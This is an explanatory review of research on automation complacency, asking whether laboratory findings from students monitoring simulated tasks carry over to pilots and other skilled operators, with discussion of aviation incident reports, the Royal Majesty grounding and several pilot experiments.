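# Automation complacency in students and in skilled workers: do the laboratory findings generalise?

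## The objection and the terms needed to judge it

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to monitor it less than the situation warrants, so that they miss its failures or notice them late. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have been interested in it since the 1970s, at first because of autopilots and cockpit warning systems. Most of the experiments that established the effect tested college students on simplified computer tasks. Critics have doubted that the findings apply to pilots, doctors and control-room staff, who train for years and use equipment that seldom fails.

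### Terms

Airport baggage screening illustrates most of the terms. A security officer looks at X-ray images of bags with a computer aid that draws a box around anything resembling a weapon. The aid's *reliability* is the share of bags it handles correctly, say 95 in 100, and each bag it gets wrong is an *automation failure*. If the aid misses a knife and the officer, seeing no box, lets the bag through, the officer has made an *omission error*, which means failing to act because the automation gave no warning. If the aid marks a hairdryer as a bomb and an officer who would have recognised it without help evacuates the hall, the officer has made a *commission error*, which means acting on automated advice that is wrong.

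*Compliance* and *reliance* describe how the officer treats the aid day to day, whether or not it is right. Compliance is opening a bag because there is a box on it, and reliance is waving a bag through because there is no box. The two can change separately, since false alarms mostly reduce compliance and misses mostly reduce reliance.

*Automation bias* means using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, as an officer does who looks only inside the boxes. It overlaps with complacency. People usually speak of complacency when someone monitors a machine that does a job, such as an autopilot, and of automation bias when someone makes decisions with a machine that gives advice, but either can lead to an omission error.

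Definitions of complacency vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that they mostly share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. The norm is the awkward element, because someone has to decide how much checking is enough.

### The standard test

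A missed failure proves little on its own, since the event may simply have been hard to see. The usual experiment therefore compares detection of the same event with and without automation. Take a gauge whose needle sometimes drifts out of range. In the *manual condition* participants watch the gauge and correct every drift themselves. In the automated condition a program makes the corrections, but now and then it fails to, and the participants must step in. The measure is a difference between two probabilities:

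effect = P(detection in the manual condition) − P(detection when the automation fails)

In an invented example, people catch 80 of 100 drifts by hand but only 50 of the 100 that the program lets pass, so automation lowers their detection rate by 30 percentage points. The needle moves the same way both times, so poor visibility cannot explain the gap. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1993. Researchers use the same comparison to study wrong advice. They show people a case with a mistaken aid and with no aid, and count how many more get it wrong with the aid.

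The effect seems to need *multiple-task load*, meaning other tasks that compete with the automated one for attention. In the research that Merritt and colleagues review, the automation's reliability affected how well people caught its failures when they had several tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. This suggests that attention shifts to the tasks people still have to do by hand. Eye-tracking results partly support this explanation. People who missed failures had looked less at the automated display, but moving it to the middle of the screen did not solve the problem, so people can evidently look at a display without taking in what it shows.

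Even in a careful experiment, the two conditions differ in how often people need to act. People working by hand deal with every drift, while those using automation need to act only on the few that the program misses. Rare events are harder to spot with or without automation, so part of the measured gap may come from rarity. It seems fair to count this as an effect of automation, since automation also makes such events rare in real jobs, but the size of the effect then depends on how often the experimenter lets the automation fail.

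### What incident and accident reports can show

The idea of complacency predates the test. In April 1976 the US space agency NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which let anyone in aviation report a hazard confidentially. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, had asked NASA to run it because NASA had no enforcement powers. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, 62% from pilots and other aircrew and 34% from air traffic control staff.

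Two of the cases they reproduced show why automation already worried them. At the Miami control centre, the radar data processing failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" indication failed too, so the controllers' picture still looked normal, and anyone might commit an omission error there, complacent or not. In the other case, an airline pilot landing at San Francisco with stuck flaps deliberately steepened the descent. This set off the ground proximity warning and its command to pull up, but the pilot landed anyway. The pilot was a skilled professional and had reasons for this low compliance, writing that it takes only a few malfunctions to create real doubt about such a system.

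ASRS also supplied a definition of complacency that is still in use. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) gives it as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ...". The review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) credits the wording to page 23 of ASRS's first quarterly report. That report ends on page 21 and contains no definition of complacency, so the wording presumably comes from another ASRS document.

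Five years after ASRS opened, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener asked in the title of a paper whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety, and he called for experiments on it. *Complacency*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a definition from Wiener's paper in which experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency. If that is right, skilled workers should be more prone to it than students, the reverse of what later critics supposed.

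The accident that writers on the subject cite most often is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston around midday on June 9, 1995. Shortly afterwards the cable came away from its GPS antenna. As Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) reconstruct the sequence, the GPS unit lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning (estimating position from course and speed), and the autopilot went on following those estimates. The ship ran aground the next day on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was then about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to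 the cruise line, the NTSB gave the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge as part of the probable cause, along with the company's own failures. *On Your Watch*, a paper on bridge automation, instead argues that computerisation had created new ways for things to go wrong, and that designers need to make automated systems better team players.

So professionals on a real ship can fail to notice for more than a day that their automation has failed. We can't calculate how often this happens from accidents alone, because we also need to know how many times the automation failed, including the times when somebody caught it. Suppose ten ships ran aground in a year after undetected GPS failures. Officers missed half the failures if GPS failed 20 times that year, but only one in a thousand if it failed 10,000 times.

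Voluntary reports have a different gap, because a crew cannot report a failure it never notices. Billings and colleagues called their discussion "necessarily narrative rather than statistical" because they did not yet have the tools for statistical analysis. Statistics came later, but only as shares of what people reported. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the main problem and distraction by other tasks was the most frequent reason for it. The analysis helps identify what goes wrong when incidents occur, but it does not give a rate per flight.

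Counts of accidents involving complacency also depend on whether accident reports use the word. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) told pilots that complacency may contribute to an accident but would not be specifically listed as a factor. Accidents also lack a manual condition for comparison. The officers who hit a shoal between Bermuda and Boston were not tested on the same voyage without GPS, so we can't tell whether they would have hit it anyway.

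### The folk-model dispute

Some critics reject the concept of complacency itself, whether the participants are students or skilled workers. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argue that folk models substitute one label for another instead of breaking the phenomenon down into measurable parts, that they cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

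SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, sets out the complaint about labels by listing terms the literature has equated with complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). None of these terms comes with a psychological mechanism. Self-satisfaction is no easier to find in a controller's behaviour than complacency, and the ASRS definition opens with "self-satisfaction". The complaint about falsification applies if an investigator calls every officer who missed a failure complacent and the miss is the only evidence, because no observation could then count against the diagnosis. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since extended the criticism to their whole field and its habit of viewing people as components of a work system.

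Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They pointed to a large body of experiments on the three constructs in the title and argued that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, separately from how well the person performs. This makes the constructs testable, because they can fail to predict performance. Complacency is not one of the three, though it is closely related to trust.

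The critics seem to be right that when accident investigators cite complacency, the term often adds nothing to "they did not notice". Their objection is much weaker against the standard test, because the hypothesis would fail if people detected just as many events under automation as by hand, and they could. However, the test cannot show whether the people who looked less were wrong to do so. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that inferring complacency only from errors is somewhat circular, and they describe a proposal to compare a person's rate of checking with an optimal rate instead.

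### The objection in four parts

The objection about students is that the experiments found an effect that may not extend to skilled workers. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss it in their review under the headings of expertise and realism, noting that the early participants were mostly novices doing simple tasks, so experts with real equipment might do better. They conclude that both novices and experts show complacency and that simple practice does not remove it.

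*Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), repeats a blunter version of the objection, that results from "small-world" simulations with college students do not necessarily generalise. This caution comes from *Trust in Automation* (2013), by Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw. It concerns trust, so it applies to complacency only by extension.

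Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, made nearly the opposite complaint, that most trust research had used highly specialised tasks and highly trained people and might not apply to consumer products. The paper's example is Lee and Moray's 1992 study of simulated process control, which Balfe and colleagues count among the laboratory work that may not transfer to real operations. Both descriptions can be fair, because a task can be both specialised and artificial. The contrast suggests that "students in a laboratory" combines several factors that need separate tests.

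Student participants know little about the domain. Trained workers may have better scanning habits and a better idea of when the equipment goes wrong, but if the definition in Wiener's paper is right, their experience may make them worse at monitoring. The cleanest test gives both groups the same task. The questionnaires in this field also rely on students. Gawron notes that 139 undergraduates supplied the data for the original scale of "complacency potential", which included an item on cash machines and bank tellers.

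The objection depends partly on how realistic the task and the automation are. In many experiments the automation is either on or off. The route-setting system that Balfe and colleagues studied lets signallers leave it running and override it for a single train or stretch of track, so they can manage it in ways that students in those experiments can't. Evidence on this point has to come from high-quality simulators or from people doing their real jobs.

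An hour-long laboratory experiment needs the automation to fail within that hour, but real equipment may go for months without a failure. Merritt and colleagues report that people tend to catch more failures when the automation is less reliable, so the laboratory results probably understate complacency at work. Anyone who cites unrealistic failure rates as a reason to expect less complacency at work would need to explain why this pattern doesn't hold there.

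Part of the objection concerns the participants' stakes and their experience, which here means history with the particular system, not skill at the job. Balfe and colleagues point out that some aspects of trust take longer to develop than an experiment lasts, and that a laboratory's incentives are only a substitute for real ones. A veteran pilot trying a new aid in a university simulator has the skill but no history with the aid and no passengers. This is the hardest part of the objection to test, because nobody can ethically arrange for automation to fail when lives depend on it.

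### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, gives a general answer to complaints of this kind. Mook argued that many good experiments do not need external validity, which is the degree to which a result holds for other people and settings. Studies that estimate a quantity in a population, as an opinion poll does, need a representative sample. Other studies test whether something can happen at all, or whether a theory's prediction comes true under conditions where it should.

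One of Mook's examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth mother even when a wire one gave the milk. The result counted against the theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them, even though wire mothers do not exist in nature and the laboratory monkeys were not a representative sample of any wider population.

The student experiments can show that a person who has other work to do while using fairly reliable automation can miss events that the same person would catch when doing the task manually. That is enough to refute the assumption that a human supervisor will catch whatever the machine misses.

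Mook's defence leaves the size of the effect outside the laboratory unknown, and in a given workplace it could be close to zero. Training, procedures or a second crew member might counteract the process so well that it hardly ever matters. The defence also doesn't justify using student data to claim that pilots or radiologists miss a certain share of automation failures, because an estimate about a population requires data from that population.

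## Student experiments on a simulated flight task

One of the earliest experiments on complacency found hardly any. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested 40 paid university students for the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency planned to give controllers computer aids to point out possible conflicts between aircraft, and the worry was that controllers would stop looking for conflicts the aids missed.

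Each student spent two hours at a console that looked like a radar unit while a recording of real control-room noise played. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a small block of text giving its altitude and speed. The hard part was noticing when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant comparing the numbers repeatedly. Half the students did this unaided, and the other half had an aid that announced such pairs. Students with the aid were told that it would miss a few pairs and that catching those was an important part of the task.

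The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one early in the session and one in the last half-hour. All 20 students with the aid and all 20 without it caught the early pair. The late pair was caught by 15 of the students with the aid and 16 of those without. The aid slowed students down at first. Those who had it took an average of 28 seconds to notice the early pair, compared with 14 seconds for the others, but by the end of the session the gap had shrunk to about two seconds, which could easily be chance.

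A result this close doesn't rule out complacency. With only 40 chances in each group, the true difference in detection could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 percentage points in the aid's favour to 16 points against it. But Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that students would rely on the aid more as the session went on, and there was no sign of that. They suspected the students had simply tried hard, because college students in their laboratory tended to take the task seriously and these students knew they were the backup. They also warned against generalising to real control rooms, where failures would be much rarer, and thought definitive answers might need long field studies with deliberately introduced failures.

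### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, got a very different result. Prinzel (2002), in the NASA report *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, writes that they thought the earlier students had not become complacent because the session was fairly short and the students had only one task, whereas the pilots in ASRS reports of complacency usually had several. Session length is a poor explanation, since complacency appeared after only about 20 minutes in Parasuraman and colleagues' own experiment. The number of tasks turned out to explain the difference much better.

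Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, describe in more detail what appears to be the first of the article's two experiments. Their 24 participants were adults aged 19 to 43, so "students" may be a loose label for some of them. Each person worked at a computer screen with three windows:

- **Tracking.** A circle drifted about, and the participant used a joystick to keep it in the centre.
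- **Fuel management.** The participant switched pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level.
- **System monitoring.** Four meters showed temperatures and pressures, with pointers that wavered around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction.

Participants always did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while the computer did the monitoring. Normally a red light came on when a pointer shifted, and the computer corrected the pointer within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press the key for that meter. After a correct response, the pointer jumped back to the centre and held still for a moment. If the participant didn't respond, the malfunction ended after the ten seconds.

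The groups differed in how many of the 16 malfunctions the computer handled. In the constant-reliability condition, it handled the same number in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the lower level as 52%, but the 1992 report and Prinzel both give 56.25%, which matches 9 out of 16. The 40 people mentioned in the article's abstract are the total for both experiments.

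After ten minutes of practice by hand, all participants did four half-hour sessions. Detection was similar under constant and variable reliability for the first ten minutes, then diverged. The rates usually quoted are 33% of automation failures caught under constant reliability and 82% under variable reliability, a gap of 49 percentage points. The gap is also quoted as a "149%" difference, which expresses it as a proportion of the lower rate (49 ÷ 33 is about 1.48, and unrounded rates presumably give 1.49). That arithmetic is correct, but 49 points is the number to compare with other studies.

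Differences in the average number of failures, in initial detection skill or in neglect of the other tasks don't explain why the variable group monitored better. People in the constant condition had either two or seven failures per block, and people in the variable condition alternated between two and seven, so both groups averaged four and a half. Both groups had detected malfunctions well during manual practice. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management.

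Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a first impression of something and stop questioning it if later encounters fit. People have reason to revise their first impression of automation if its behaviour keeps changing, but not if it stays the same. This fits the finding that the groups started out similar and then diverged, though the experiment did not measure anyone's impressions directly.

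In the final 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a total breakdown, so the students had to respond to all 16 malfunctions in each block. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group, even though the meters were now going wrong more than once a minute.

The article's other experiment removed the tracking and fuel management tasks. With only the meters to watch, people caught nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This is the best evidence that complacency depends on multiple-task load, and it agrees with Thackray and Touchstone's result.

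The instructions may have mattered too. Thackray and Touchstone told their students that backing up the aid was an important part of the job. Parasuraman and colleagues told theirs to focus on tracking and fuel management because the computer would handle the meters. They added that the computer was not completely reliable and that the students had to catch what it missed. The constant and variable groups received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them. They may well have lowered detection in both groups, and a student who neglected the meters was partly doing as asked. Employers also tell people what to attend to, so there might be less complacency in a workplace that stresses the backup role than there was in this experiment.

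It is also hard to say how much monitoring would have been enough. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a person had to check all four meters at least 60 times in each ten-minute block to be sure of catching every one. At high reliability, those checks would have found two failures. Studies of rail signallers address more directly whether a miss under these conditions proves that someone monitored too little. The variable group's 82% detection rate at least shows that much better monitoring was possible without any loss on the other tasks.

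### Failure rates in the laboratory and at work

Even the better automation in this experiment missed one malfunction in eight, or 12 an hour. No airline would keep a warning system that failed so often. In 1984, the vigilance researcher Craig estimated that a person monitoring a real system might meet one critical signal in about two weeks. If two weeks means 80 working hours, the participants met failures nearly a thousand times as often.

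The experimenters needed that many failures to calculate a detection rate for each person and see how it changed. Each person in the high-reliability group faced 20 failures before the final breakdown. If the automation fails only once, each participant contributes a single hit or miss, and estimating the detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 people per condition. At Craig's rate, each of those 100 people would have to work for two weeks, a total of nearly four years of working time for one condition.

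*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) addressed the possible objection that the earlier experiment showed how people treat bad equipment. In this study, the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Participants who also had the other tasks to do often missed the failure, and they did worse when it came late in the session than early.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports a similar result over a longer period. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and part of the research tested whether they would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Levels of reliability that Bailey and Scerbo considered realistic "severely impaired" monitoring, and the more demanding displays made monitoring worse. *The Effects of Operator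 Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation with the same two-study design, reports the same pattern. The paper and the dissertation probably report the same data, so they should count as one replication.

These experiments show that complacency also occurs when automation fails less often than every few minutes. Their conditions are still far from those of the workplace, since one failure in half an hour is about 160 times Craig's rate.

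### Whether people miss rarer failures more often

Merritt and colleagues report that people miss a larger share of failures when automation is more reliable, and Bailey and Scerbo's results follow the same pattern. Applying this pattern beyond the reliability levels tested would be an extrapolation.

Other results fit less well. In the 1992 report, people using automation that was 87.5% reliable did no worse than people using automation that was 56.25% reliable, which surprised Parasuraman and colleagues. Each group had only a few people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) had a larger sample of 96, and detection hardly changed between displays with 70%, 85% and 95% reliability. But each participant watched all three displays at once and divided attention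 about equally among them, as if trusting the system as a whole. Someone who treats three displays alike will do about equally well on each, even if they would have done worse with only the 95% display to watch. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people mostly don't adjust to the reliability of individual displays, but it is a weak test of whether people miss more failures when failures are rare.

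*Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) tested automation that rarely failed. In it, 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% noticed the miss, while 67% noticed the false alarm. The detection rate for the miss is close to the 33% from 1993, although failures were far less frequent. It is also much lower than the 87.5% that Thackray and Touchstone's students achieved when their aid failed only twice in two hours. The tasks were too different for these numbers to establish a trend, but they show that the rarity of failures is only one of several influences on detection.

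Rarity alone can make people miss many more targets. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which untrained people searched bags for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when only 2% of the bags did. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people watching traffic videos were also less likely to report a hazard when hazards were rare, but the effect was much smaller when the experimenters gave no feedback.

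This complicates the extrapolation, because detection may fall just as much by hand as with automation. Suppose people catch 80% of frequent faults by hand and 50% with automation. If the faults become very rare, the rates might drop to 50% and 20%. Workers would miss many more faults, but automation would still account for a difference of 30 points. Showing that complacency itself gets worse would require evidence that detection falls faster with automation than by hand. A detection rate such as the 34% for near-perfect automation can't establish that by itself.

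People's expectations of automation seem to affect how well they monitor it, apart from their experience with it. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) ran a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation missed a single conflict, and they used instructions to change how reliable participants thought it was. Participants were better at noticing the failure if it came when they expected low reliability. A controller who knows that an aid is less reliable in certain weather might watch it more closely then, but a student new to the aid can't do that unless someone explains when it is likely to fail. So skilled workers who know when failures are likely need not become careless, even if the overall failure rate is low.

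In the same experiment, automation reduced the participants' workload, but they did no better at the remaining tasks. The constant group in the 1992 report likewise monitored poorly with no measurable benefit. If people were sensibly moving effort from the automated task to the manual ones, they should do better at the manual ones. Either the improvement is too small for these measures to detect, or people don't use some of the effort they save.

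### The first failure

People who have seen a system work perfectly could be at their worst when it first fails and then become more careful. If so, experiments that average over repeated failures would understate the problem at work, where the first failure someone meets may be the only one in years.

The evidence for such a first-failure effect is mixed. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, a 2015 paper by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. After several trials with a perfect aid, some of them lost the aid and others got wrong advice from it. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate than before, and wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. So an unexpected failure after a perfect record can harm performance, but only a comparison with later failures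 could show whether the first has a larger effect.

Thackray and Touchstone's results allow that comparison. The aid slowed students down significantly only at its first failure, but the times suggest that the gap later narrowed mainly because the unaided students tired, taking 14 seconds to notice the early failure and 24 to notice the late one. Students with the aid barely improved, from 28 seconds to 26, so the results support the effect less than they first appear to.

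The results from the constant-reliability groups of 1992 are even harder to reconcile with a strong first-failure effect. These groups met either 20 or 70 failures before the final breakdown, yet their detection stayed low throughout. This is probably because people learn from a failure only if they notice it. Participants got feedback when they caught a malfunction, but a malfunction they missed disappeared after ten seconds. The 2023 study by Foroughi and colleagues fits this explanation, because trust in the automation fell among people who noticed its failures and rose among those who did not.

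That finding also affects how to interpret the link between trust and poor monitoring, which Bailey and Scerbo found in both of their studies. Trust may make people watch less, but people who miss a failure are also bound to trust the system more, because as far as they know it has worked perfectly. The same loop could operate at work wherever a missed failure does no visible harm.

### Practice

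Singh, Tiwari and Singh varied how long participants trained with the automation, which might reduce complacency if it came from unfamiliarity with the system. They gave 120 non-pilots ten minutes of manual practice plus either 30 or 60 minutes with the automation, then tested them on the three-window task at low, moderate or high automation reliability. Constant high reliability still increased complacency, and they list no benefit from the longer training among their main results. Participants also found the work less demanding by the end.

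More experience with reliable automation may even make monitoring worse, as it did in Bailey and Scerbo's research and as one would expect from the definition in Wiener's 1981 paper. This partly answers the objection about people's history with their equipment, since longer use did not make them more careful over the periods these experiments cover. But three sessions are a very short history, and they include none of the breakdowns, near misses and stories from colleagues through which workers learn what a machine gets wrong.

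The participants also learned only which keys to press and how often the computer fixed the meters. Nobody had taught them to scan instruments in a fixed order, and they did not know what a rising engine temperature might lead to, so a shifted pointer had no further meaning for them. Missing one had no serious consequences. More student experiments can't settle whether professional training would have made a difference, but the three-window task is simple enough to give to pilots too.

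## Pilots on the students' task and with an engine alerting system

Parasuraman's laboratory gave the three-window task to pilots almost as soon as it had results from students. The study usually cited is a book chapter by Singh, Molloy, Mouloua, Deaton and Parasuraman, *Cognitive Ergonomics of Cockpit Automation* (1998). They compared nonpilots with pilots who averaged about 440 hours of flying. Both groups caught fewer malfunctions with the automation than by hand, and the pilots caught more than the nonpilots.

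The detection rates appear in an earlier conference paper by Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn, which compares 8 pilots with 12 nonpilots. Morrison (1993) reprinted it for the US Navy in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*. Three of the paper's four authors also co-wrote the 1998 chapter. In the paper, they thank Deaton, a fourth author of the chapter, for help in testing pilots. The chapter and the paper therefore probably describe the same pilots and should count as one study.

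The pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand and, when the automation was monitoring, about 55% of those it missed. For nonpilots, the paper quotes the original experiment, in which detection fell from over 75% to about 32%. Parasuraman and colleagues call this the same pattern in both groups. Detection did fall in both, but by about 15 percentage points for pilots and more than 40 for nonpilots. The pilots were no better than the nonpilots at monitoring by hand, so their advantage appeared only when the computer took over the meters. These figures partly support the critics, because the effect in pilots was only about a third as large.

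With only eight pilots, we can't be confident of that fraction. If one pilot had gone from catching everything to catching nothing, the group's average would have dropped by 12.5 percentage points, which is most of the effect. The paper gives no measure of how much the pilots varied and no significance test for their decline. The groups may also have differed in more than flying experience. Staff at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University helped to test the pilots, and people who fly may try harder at a task that looks like a cockpit.

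The 15-point difference could also have other causes. There were 16 malfunctions per block in the manual condition and they were much less frequent under automation. Participants also did the manual block first, when they were fresh.

A second experiment with pilots, in the same paper, addresses most of this. One group used the automation throughout, while the other took over the meters manually for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. The two groups had detected failures equally well before then. Afterwards, the group that had taken over did significantly better, although both groups were using the automation again and had been working for equally long. Neither tiredness nor the rarity of failures can explain that difference. The pilots could evidently monitor better than they had been doing. The manual block may have worked partly as a refresher, since the pilots saw many malfunctions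 in a short time, but they had all practised by hand at the start.

Nonpilots responded in the same way. Their detection rate was about 35% before the manual block and averaged about 62% after it. The benefit tended to fade, but a second manual block helped to maintain it in a further experiment with only nonpilots.

These results address only one part of the objection about students, because the participants were now pilots but the automation was as artificial as before. A pilot's habit of scanning instruments might carry over to the four meters, but knowledge of engines wouldn't help, since the meters weren't connected to one. The task may therefore understate how well pilots monitor a real aircraft. On the other hand, the frequent failures may have kept them unusually alert.

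### An engine alerting system

Galster and Parasuraman (2001) used more realistic equipment. They tested general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military. The pilots had instrument ratings, which qualified them to fly in cloud without seeing the ground. They performed a combination of flight tasks with an engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS).

An EICAS collects engine readings from sensors, shows the main ones on a screen and compares them with set limits. When a reading goes out of limits, the system displays a written message coloured according to its urgency, and serious messages come with a sound. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the example of an EICAS announcing an engine fire. A pilot who would otherwise look over the gauges regularly to find faults can wait for a message instead, but risks an omission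 error if the message doesn't come.

The pilots had to detect engine malfunctions while flying, and they did worse with the engine alerting system (EICAS) than in the manual condition. The difference presumably came from malfunctions the system did not announce, since an announced fault is hard to miss. The task closely resembles the students', but with the meters replaced by a kind of display that manufacturers install in aircraft.

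This result is known mainly from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which gives the direction of the difference but not the number of pilots or their detection rates. The study is therefore evidence that realistic equipment doesn't eliminate the effect, but it can't show whether the effect was larger or smaller than the 15-point loss among the earlier pilots. The paper's title calls it an evaluation of countermeasures, so its main purpose was probably to test remedies for a problem that Galster and Parasuraman already considered real.

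Realistic equipment can also be unfamiliar. EICAS displays were standard in large airliners by 2001, but most light aircraft still had separate gauges, so many of these pilots probably had no experience, good or bad, of relying on one.

### Choosing to use automation

People in the three-window experiments had no say in whether the automation was on, whereas real pilots can often switch an autopilot on and off. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), whose paper set much of the field's vocabulary, reserved the word "use" for this voluntary switching. They called overreliance "misuse" and listed monitoring failures among its possible results. They called neglecting automation that would have helped "disuse". Bender et al. (2025) still apply the three terms to pilots working with autopilots and flight management systems, the computers that handle navigation.

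People can use an aid without becoming complacent about it, and they can be complacent about an aid they didn't choose to use. A pilot may switch on the autopilot and check it every few seconds, while another may have no choice about an alerting system and never check whether it is right. Drzakowski built a thesis around this distinction, treating whether to use an automatic system and whether to monitor it for errors as separate decisions that people can get wrong. In a simulated security screening task with 253 undergraduates, trust in the system affected both decisions. The two are therefore related, but the number of people who leave a machine switched on doesn't show how many would miss its failures.

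Victor Riley, who worked at the manufacturer Honeywell, studied the first decision. As Gawron describes the experiments, participants had two simple jobs on a computer. They sorted characters into letters and numbers, and they moved a marker back to its target whenever it drifted away. They could hand the sorting over to an automated system that was right either 90% of the time or 50%, which is no better than guessing between two categories.

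Riley first tested undergraduates. Only about 35% of them used the automation under normal conditions, and 50% used it when the workload was high. The share did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

There are at least two possible explanations for why pilots left the unreliable system on. Some may not have noticed that its answers had become unreliable, in which case they were probably complacent. Others may have noticed but left it on because they expected it to recover or were busy with the marker. Those pilots were monitoring well enough, whether or not their decision was a good one. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to ask the pilots what they had noticed or see whether they corrected the wrong answers. Gawron's summary doesn't mention either check.

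Gawron's figures also don't allow a fair comparison between pilots and students. The student figure is the share who used the automation before and after a failure, while the pilot figure, a third, is the share who never stopped using it. The other two-thirds of the pilots include anyone who switched it off at some point and anyone who hadn't switched it on. Gawron gives no sample sizes, so a third could be 4 pilots out of 12 or 20 out of 60.

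The US Army study *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) examined the same kind of choice in much more experienced pilots, 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,188 flight hours. Their task was developed from the students' task, with a communications job added to the tracking, fuel management and meters. In each of four trials of about five minutes, the aviators could turn on automation for any of the four jobs, either unprompted or when a prompt appeared because their performance had slipped.

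The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two, but this made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it. They may have had too little time to notice. They may also have had no good reason to switch it off, if even the less reliable version did better than an overloaded person would do alone. The experimenters varied reliability by changing how quickly and how closely the automation kept each job on target, so the less reliable version was still useful, and aviators who used automation more got better scores overall.

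The pilots' use of the automation depended more on workload than on reliability. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high, much as Riley's students used automation more when they were busy. The pilots' ratings of their trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it. This differs from Drzakowski's result with students, but a sample of 17 is too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use.

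The aviators turned on automation unprompted for fuel management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for the meters in only 24. The original experiment, which produced complacency in students, automated only the meters. These aviators mostly avoided that arrangement when they had the choice. This would be reassuring if pilots always had the choice, but an EICAS takes over much of the monitoring whether or not the pilot would have chosen to automate it.

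### The pilots' experience and the source of the evidence

The pilots in the 1998 chapter were skilled but had little experience by airline standards, averaging 440 flight hours. Since 2013, a copilot at a US airline has generally needed at least 1,500 hours, although some pilots with military or university training can qualify with as few as 750. When the chapter appeared, US airlines could hire copilots who held only a commercial licence, which took about 250 hours, and European airlines can still hire copilots with around 200. A pilot with 440 hours is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a new copilot at some airlines, but not for a captain. Flying a light aircraft also doesn't teach someone to work in a crew of two, in which one pilot's duties include checking what the other pilot and the automation are doing.

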